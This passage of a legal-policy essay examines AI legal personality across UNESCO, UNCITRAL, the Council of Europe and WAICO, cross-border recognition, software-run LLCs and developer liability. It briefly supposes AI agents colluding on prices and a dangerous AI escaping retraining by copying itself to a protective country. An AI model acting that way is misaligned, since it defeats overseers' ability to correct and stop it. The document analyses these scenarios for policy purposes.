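States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", so a state that made robots legal persons would be going against advice but would not be breaking a treaty. The chapter on monitoring asks governments to evaluate their AI policies and UNESCO to develop a method for assessing each country's readiness. The chapter doesn't mention legal personality, so the Recommendation doesn't ask governments to report on it.

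UNESCO's Recommendation needed its explicit clause against legal personality. Without it, a state could have met the requirement that responsibility lie with natural or legal persons by making a robot a legal person and holding the robot responsible. Under another paragraph, states should always be able to attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", which seems to exclude new kinds of legal person, such as Guo's electronic person.

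*Legal personality & AI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized a similar clause in UNESCO's first draft. It accepted that the clause would stop companies from escaping liability, but objected that it would also rule out a legal entity run entirely by software. It supported this objection by suggesting that a company is itself a sort of artificial agent.

UNESCO's final wording opposes legal personality only for AI systems "themselves", so it may not rule out a company that people register and then let software make all the decisions for. The legal person would be the company, not the software. The same reading would allow a registered fund that does business through software, which was one answer to Choi's problem of copies. The Recommendation separately requires that some human or organization involved in developing or using the software still answer for it.

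UNESCO opposes legal personality for AI on grounds of accountability. The Recommendation does not consider whether an AI could have interests of its own, although it expresses concern for animal welfare and for "other living beings". It says users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI that imitates one, and governments should make people aware of the tendency to treat AI as human. Its concern seems to be that people will mistake machines for living beings, rather than that they might wrong the machines.

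### How a machine buys flour

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws, which national legislatures can copy, change or ignore. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended the law to all states in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024).

Participants from outside the West were also involved in this work. Vietnam coordinated the resolution, according to VOV World, and ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, says its experts took part in UNCITRAL's session. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries, which include India, Nigeria and South Africa, adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

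In the official guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a system has a will. But the statement about personality appears only in the guide, and the articles of the Model Law do not forbid a state from making an AI a legal person.

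Suppose a bakery chain in Nairobi uses an AI agent that orders 500 sacks of flour from a mill, and nobody at the bakery sees the order. Under Article 5, neither the bakery nor the mill can get out of the contract merely because no human reviewed it.

Article 7 determines whose order it was. If the bakery and the mill have agreed on a procedure, for example by joining a trading platform that attributes each order to the account holder, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes the order to the person who used the system to place it. A court would look at who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the order. These factors point to the bakery rather than the software company, so the bakery owes the mill $15,000 and the agent has no liability.

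Suppose the agent orders 50,000 sacks. This is still the bakery's order, since Article 7 does not let anyone deny attribution merely because the result was unexpected. But the bakery may not have to pay for the flour. Under Article 8, the mill cannot rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it. If the bakery had ordered about 500 sacks a month for years, the mill should probably have checked. If the agent had ordered 700, the mill would have had little reason to be suspicious, and the bakery would owe $21,000. Article 8 is optional, and a country that leaves it out would rely on its ordinary rules about mistakes in contracts.

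If the mill also uses an AI agent, nobody there sees the order for 50,000 sacks either, but a court can still ask what the mill should have known. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for inferring what people intend or know from how they design and use their systems, but decided to leave such inferences to judges.

Article 10 prevents people from using automation as an excuse for breaking the law. If the bakery's agent colluded with other buyers' agents to keep the price of flour down, the bakery could not escape competition law by blaming the software.

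The Model Law would also normally bind a shop to a price negotiated by its AI agent, even if nobody there had chosen that price. The Hangzhou Internet Court did not have to decide such a case. Liang, who sued over the invented campus, would probably still lose under the Model Law, because the company did not run its chatbot to promise compensation and Liang had good reason to suspect that the company did not expect the message.

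However, the Model Law covers only contracts. The bakery and the mill can agree in advance who bears the risk of a strange order, but a pedestrian cannot agree terms with the operator of every delivery robot in the city. UNCITRAL suggests that the Model Law's principles might guide states in other areas, but it did not try to write rules on injuries, where national laws differ much more.

### A treaty that is silent on status

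The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written a treaty on AI called the Framework Convention. States that ratify it would have to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide for suitable oversight. The convention does not mention legal personality, so a state could apparently join it and still create an electronic person, as long as victims had effective remedies.

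Non-European states can also join the convention. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan have signed it. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, has not. By August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified, according to Magliveras (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect.

### The agreements and statements of 2026

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also names Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Magliveras goes through the agreement's main articles and mentions no clause on the legal status of AI.

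The agreement calls for a "human-centric approach" to AI, which does not rule out legal personality. Choi in South Korea, and Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei in China, want to make AI a legal person because they think it would benefit human beings, so they could also endorse this wording.

WAICO could take up the question later, since one of its functions is to align its members' rules on AI. Its council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. If all 29 founders join, a quorum would be 20 members, so 14 votes could be enough to pass a decision. Magliveras thinks the organization could issue legally binding principles. But it will start work after only three ratifications, and nobody knows how many of the other founders will ratify.

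China also released an action plan on AI ethics governance that month. According to CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*, the plan calls on countries to develop approaches suited to their national conditions. CADE's short summary does not mention legal status or human control, but the call for national approaches seems to leave each country free to decide AI's legal status for itself.

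Other forums have focused on who should make the rules. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance. *Trends in Global AI Governance* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarizes the statement as opposing fragmented governance and putting the United Nations at the centre. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras says that it cannot produce binding law and that no AI treaty is under discussion at the UN.

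According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this point.

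China had used this language before. In November 2025, China (2025) sent a UN commission its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which also calls for AI to remain under human control. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI "should be under human control" however the technology evolves, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. China's account of the November talks therefore looks more like standard Chinese wording than the result of negotiations with the United States.

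### Control is not the same as status

A government could keep its promise of human control and still give an AI system rights and duties. Whether people can direct and stop a system doesn't determine its legal status, meaning whether it can have rights and duties. A company is a legal person even though its shareholders control it, and a computer virus is a legal object even though it may be beyond anyone's control. The robot-agent in Russia's Grishin draft would have rights and duties, but its holder would control its settings.

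A state that promises to keep AI under human control could still give an AI some rights, but not those that conflict with that control. If an AI had a right not to be switched off, people could not lawfully stop it. Iwai's theory of companies suggests that an AI would also be hard to control if it could buy a controlling stake in the company that owned it.

Human control also affects whether it is fair to hold people responsible for AI. In a discussion of weapons, Yao Xu and colleagues warn that declaring a system under human control is not enough. In many supposedly supervised systems, the human does little more than approve the machine's choices. The same could happen at the bakery if a manager had to approve 2,000 orders a day. The Model Law would still attribute the orders to the bakery, which seems fairer than blaming the manager because the bakery chose to use the agent and profits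 from it.

### How deep is the agreement?

States had to give up very little to reach this agreement. When UNESCO adopted its Recommendation in 2021, the European Parliament had already abandoned the idea of an "electronic person", and no government seems to have been preparing to create such a status. The Recommendation is not binding, and its clause on personality is part of just one of its 141 paragraphs. UNCITRAL assumed that existing contract law was adequate for AI and mainly clarified how to apply it. Idaho and Utah have gone further than these international texts by passing binding bans on AI personhood.

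No state is known to have had to choose between a large benefit from making AI systems legal persons and what it had agreed with other states. The agreement would be more impressive if a state had faced that choice and kept to it. States do create new legal persons together when they find them useful. UNESCO, for example, is a legal person, so it can own property and sign contracts. States have not yet found a comparable use for an AI with legal personality.

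States agree more firmly that some human or organization must answer for what an AI does. UNESCO and UNCITRAL rely on this principle, as do courts and lawmakers in countries that disagree about much else in AI policy. The principle would probably last if circumstances changed, because victims and trading partners would still want someone who can pay.

But this principle doesn't require states to refuse AI legal personality. Under Yuan Zeng's proposal for China, an AI would be a legal person, but victims would normally claim from the humans or companies behind it. A state that wanted to attract businesses by letting AI agents hold their own money could adopt a similar rule. It would go against UNESCO's advice on personality while respecting the reason for it. Other states might not recognize the new legal persons, however.

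The agreement also does not address whether AI systems might have moral status. UNESCO was concerned with accountability, and UNCITRAL had in mind the "weak" AI that businesses already use. If good evidence emerged that some AI systems could suffer, governments could still cite these texts on who should pay when an AI system places a bad order, but the texts contain almost nothing about what people would owe the systems.

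## What happens if one state makes an AI a legal person and others do not?

A state can make an AI a legal person under its own law, but the AI might then trade, own property and cause harm abroad. Courts elsewhere would have to decide whether to treat it as a person too. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognize it. If so, one small state could affect the law almost everywhere.

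### Foreign companies and a foreign temple

*Conflict-of-Laws Rules by Treaty*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains that in private international law, a state "recognizes" a foreign legal person when it extends to its own legal system some of the effects that the foreign system gives that person. When a Brazilian company sues a customer in Japan, the court asks whether the company exists under Brazilian law, not whether it meets Japan's requirements for forming a company. Otherwise, companies would have to incorporate again in every country where they had a customer.

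The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) tried to turn this practice into a treaty. Under its *Convention Concerning the Recognition of the Legal Personality of Foreign Companies* (1956), states would automatically recognize companies, associations and foundations from other member states if these bodies could at least sue, own property and make contracts. A state could still refuse a foreign company any right that it did not give its own companies of that type. It could also refuse recognition on grounds of public policy, and its own law would decide whether the company could operate permanently on its territory. Some states look at where a company has its central administration, and they could refuse to recognize a company registered abroad but run from their own territory.

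The 1956 Hague treaty on recognizing the legal personality of foreign companies needed five ratifications to take effect. HCCH's status page, *Convention of 1 June 1956 concerning the recognition of the legal personality*, lists three. Most countries recognize foreign companies under their national law instead.

These rules were not written for AI, and a system that runs on servers in four countries has no obvious central administration. The treaty also would not have covered an AI that was a person in its own right. Japan's Civil Code similarly recognizes foreign states and foreign companies, but recognizes other foreign juridical persons only if a statute or treaty provides for it. A Japanese court would therefore probably refuse to recognize a foreign electronic person but accept a foreign company that only ran the same software.

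English courts have been more flexible. In 1991 the Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple in Tamil Nadu recover a bronze statue of the god Shiva that had been found in London. The temple was a legal person under Indian law, though it would not have been under English law, and the judges saw nothing contrary to English public policy in letting it sue. This is probably the closest precedent for recognizing a foreign AI as a legal person, but the temple only wanted its statue back. A court might be less willing to recognize a foreign AI that used its legal personhood to limit what it owed local victims.

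*A Uniform Artificial Intelligence Statute* (Świerczyński and Więckowski, 2023) opposes legal personality for AI but accepts that another country might grant it, and examines how a Polish court might then treat the AI. If such an AI ordered furniture from a Polish factory and did not pay, the court would first have to determine which law governs the AI's status. For a company, this is normally the law of the country where it has its seat. Even if the governing law made the AI a person, the court could refuse to apply that law where the result would violate the fundamental principles of Polish law.

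Świerczyński and Więckowski want courts to use this public policy exception rarely and to consider what recognition would do in each case. Here, recognition would help the factory, which could claim the AI's money. They also recommend a new law requiring a separate act of recognition before a foreign AI counts as a person in Poland.

A Utah statute forbids the state's courts to recognize legal personhood in AI, apparently even if a foreign state has granted it. Świerczyński and Więckowski note that lawyers have criticized such blanket exclusions of foreign law and that legislators now rarely use them.

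### A company with nobody in it

Software might be able to get most of the benefits of legal personhood without a new legal status. In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law lets a program control a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company with flexible rules. In his scheme, a founder forms an LLC, writes an operating agreement that commits it to act on the program's output, and then withdraws. The LLC then has no human members, but it can still own property, make contracts and sue.

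Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined New York's statute and the model act that a number of other states follow, replied that Bayern's method would not work. Under the model act, for example, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern avoids this problem in another version, in which the founder sets up two LLCs controlled by the same program, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so neither dissolves. Scherer accepted that a program could effectively control an LLC through such a loophole. Rules for ordinary corporations often restrict companies from voting each other's shares, but LLC statutes tend to be looser.

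The law professor Lynn LoPucki found Bayern's argument convincing and alarming. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. A single government would struggle to stop them, because companies can easily move their registration and governments compete for registration fees.

Bayern's scheme has practical obstacles. Banks usually have to find out which humans own or control a company before opening an account, and a judge might decide that the founder was still in charge. But the scheme would be easier to use across borders than electronic personality, because a foreign court that recognizes an LLC does not normally ask who makes its decisions and might never learn that a program does.

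### A hundred companies and one defect

An AI may have too little money to pay the people it harms, whether it is a legal person itself or runs a company. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a November 2026 paper, summarized in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when it would still give people enough reason to be careful.

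One difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a firm has $1 million and runs 100 AI agents. If one agent's mistake costs a customer $50,000, the firm pays in full. But if the firm had first turned each agent into a separate company with $10,000, the customer could collect only that company's $10,000. Zucca argues that requiring each entity to hold some capital does little good when owners can divide their business among so many of them.

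The other difficulty is that many AI entities run on the same model. If a defect in the model makes all 100 companies cause $50,000 of harm each at the same time, the victims lose $5 million. The companies have only $1 million in total, so each victim recovers 20% of their loss. Merging the companies would not help this time, because the merged company would still have only $1 million. A shared defect would also strain insurers, much as Feng Jue feared it would strain compensation funds for self-driving cars.

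The model's developer can best prevent a shared defect, but under current liability rules it bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a bank makes loans and sells them to investors, and so has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. The developer is like the bank and the victims are like the investors, except that victims such as pedestrians can't demand a better price for taking the risk.

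Regulators deal with this problem in securitization by making the seller keep at least 5 percent of the risk. In the example, a developer that bore 5 percent of the unpaid $4 million would owe $200,000. If a $1 million test would have found the defect and prevented $5 million of harm, the developer would still save money by skipping it. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss the AI entities cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm its defects cause.

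Zucca also doubts that the usual capital rules for insurers would work. One such rule requires enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. A shared failure with a one in 1,000 chance in any year may be too rare to affect the requirement. A developer that reduced the chance to one in 10,000 would then get no credit for it.

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still be acceptable if courts treated entities under common control as one debtor, which would let the first customer collect the full $50,000. Developers would also have to be liable for defects in their models and hold enough capital to pay.

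The country that registers the AI companies may have little reason to impose these conditions, because it collects the fees while many of the victims live elsewhere. But the victims' own country can do a lot without its help. Świerczyński and Więckowski distinguish the law that governs an AI's status from the law that governs compensation for harm. A Polish court could therefore accept that the AI was a person and still hold its developer liable under the product liability rules that applied to the accident. To collect compensation, the victims would need the developer to have assets within reach of that court, or of a foreign court willing to enforce the judgment.

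### Protected in one country, switched off in another

States could also disagree about an AI's rights. Suppose country A forbids deleting or altering an AI model without a court hearing, while country B requires operators to be able to shut their systems down immediately. A company runs the same model in data centres in both countries.

If country B orders a shutdown, the company can turn off its machines there and block B's users from reaching the machines in A. This does not break A's law, because the model still exists. Alexander and colleagues rely heavily on the possibility of stopping an AI without destroying it. They compare a dangerous model to a recalled car, and argue that pausing an AI, unlike stopping a human's heart, may do it no permanent harm. They also suggest that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as they already balance free speech against rules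 on hate speech.

Pausing would not resolve every conflict. Country B might want the company to destroy all copies of the model, in case somebody steals one and restarts it. Or it might order the company to retrain the model to remove a dangerous tendency, which A would consider an unlawful alteration. The company could run a corrected copy in B and keep the original in A, unless B wanted the original destroyed. It would probably obey whichever country could hurt it more, and might leave the other one. The conflict would be worse if A's law protected every running copy, because even a routine shutdown of a machine in A would then be illegal.

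Much depends on which kind of person A thinks the AI is. Alexander and colleagues call a company's status fictional personhood and a human being's status legal identity. A fictional person's rights are "derogable", meaning the state can withdraw them for policy reasons. For example, a court can dissolve a company. If A had given the AI this status, A could agree to weaken the AI's protection in return for something from B.

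Fictional personhood would also protect the AI less than it seems to. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person would be an arrangement among human beings, and that the AI itself would still be an object, like a river or a stone idol. If B destroyed the model, the fictional person would lose an asset, as a company does when its factory burns down.

Legal identity would come with rights that a state cannot normally withdraw, such as the rights to life and freedom from slavery. A country that granted it would believe it had recognized a fact about the AI that was equally true in other countries. If another country ordered the model deleted, the first would see this as an order to kill someone. It might refuse to hand over the model, as many countries refuse to extradite suspects who could face the death penalty.

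Alexander and colleagues discuss the case of Dred Scott, an enslaved man whom the law treated as a person in one place and property in another. He sued for his freedom because he had lived where slavery was illegal, and the US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1857. Alexander and colleagues say the ruling confused the law further and contributed to the Civil War. The comparison helps show how laws on personhood can conflict across borders, but enslaved people were plainly human beings, while it is uncertain whether any AI has interests at all. Independent countries can also tolerate more disagreement than the states of one federation.

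Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour legal identity for some future AI systems, though not for today's. One of their reasons is safety, because an AI that trusted the law to respect its basic rights might be more willing to accept a recall. But a dangerous AI trying to avoid retraining would also have a reason to get a copy of itself into country A. Alexander and colleagues accept that governments might have to limit even an AI's basic rights to protect humanity, and think this would probably take a treaty signed by most UN members. That would be a slow response to an urgent danger. Allowing such limits would also make an AI's rights less secure than a human being's, which weakens the case for giving it the same status.

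### What could states agree on?

States could turn UNESCO's advice into a binding treaty against legal personality for AI. Now may be the best time, while no business depends on electronic persons and no government has promised to protect one. At least among its members, a treaty would prevent the conflict between countries A and B, and courts would not have to decide whether to recognize an electronic person. But a country that did not join could attract the registrations that members refused. The treaty would also not cover Bayern's LLCs unless it included rules on who may control a company.

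A more serious objection is that the treaty would be wrong if some AI systems came to have moral status. *personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is safer to assume that something matters than to assume it doesn't. It also claims that letting AI systems deal with people in their own right would spread power more widely, making it harder for whoever controls AI to dominate everyone else.

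The argument from caution has some force, but granting rights by mistake could also do harm. If governments gave rights to millions of AI copies that felt nothing, people might be unable to switch off dangerous systems, and no one would benefit. A ban on legal personality would also leave room for welfare laws like those for animals, though these might not be enough for an AI that could reason about its own future and object to being owned. A treaty could allow for that possibility with an expiry date, like the one Rost proposes for American bans.

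States could instead allow AI persons but require them to join a common register. Świerczyński and Więckowski favour registration, preferably at European level, and would have the law of the registering country govern the AI's status. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the United Nations guide the issuing of something like an "existence certificate". With a good register, a court anywhere could look up which law applied to an AI, who was responsible for it and how much insurance it had.

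The register would work only if enough money backed it. In the 100-company example, full cover would require $5 million instead of $1 million, and at that price many owners might not want a separate AI person. Some countries would be tempted to require less, just as some attract shipowners with lenient rules. The 1956 treaty on foreign companies is a discouraging precedent, since it required much less of states and never took effect.

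A narrower Council of Europe treaty was more successful. It requires its members to recognize one another's international non-governmental organizations, as The Philanthropist's *European Convention on the Recognition of the Legal Personality* (1988) describes. The treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect and is now in force. A register of AI persons would likewise have a better chance among a few countries with similar insurance rules than among all countries.

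Countries could also refuse to recognize one another's AI persons. This would require no treaty and would let each country experiment without imposing the results on its neighbours. A court that refused recognition could treat the AI as a tool and look for the person or company using it, as UNCITRAL's Model Law does for contracts.

However, refusing recognition could hurt the people it is meant to protect. The Polish factory might be unable to claim the AI's money because the court would not recognize the AI as a legal person that could owe a debt. If the AI had no owner, there might be nobody else to sue. A court could reduce the problem by allowing people to sue a foreign AI without allowing it to sue them, although businesses might then be reluctant to deal with Polish customers, whom their AI could not sue.

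The remaining option is for countries to agree on duties and each decide on status for themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical basis for this. Like Kurki's bundle theory, it lets societies assign rights and responsibilities separately, depending on the problem they want to solve. For example, a society could create a target for sanctions when an AI breaks a contract without first settling what kind of being the AI is.

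A treaty along these lines could require every AI system to have a solvent person or company responsible for it, make developers liable for shared defects, and ensure that someone can always stop a system. Russia could meet these duties while treating AI as an object, and so could a country that had adopted Guo's electronic person. Zucca's conditions would fit into such a treaty, since a developer can be liable for a defective model whether or not the model is a legal person.

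But states disagree about liability as well as status, so a duty that both China and the European Union could accept might be too vague to help victims. The treaty would also not cover what people owe to an AI. If it required that humans always be able to stop a system, it would rule out a right to keep running, and supporters of legal identity would see that as deciding the question of status after all.

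Agreeing on duties still seems the best place to start, because victims need someone who can pay, whatever theory of legal personality a state accepts. States could also require an operator that shuts down an advanced model to keep a secure copy, unless the copy is too dangerous to keep. This would make mistakes about moral status easier to correct, because people could restart the AI if they later decided that it had a claim to exist. Storing a model also costs little compared with training one. The duty would do less if the developer had retrained the model without keeping the earlier version, and it would not help an AI that had suffered while it was running.
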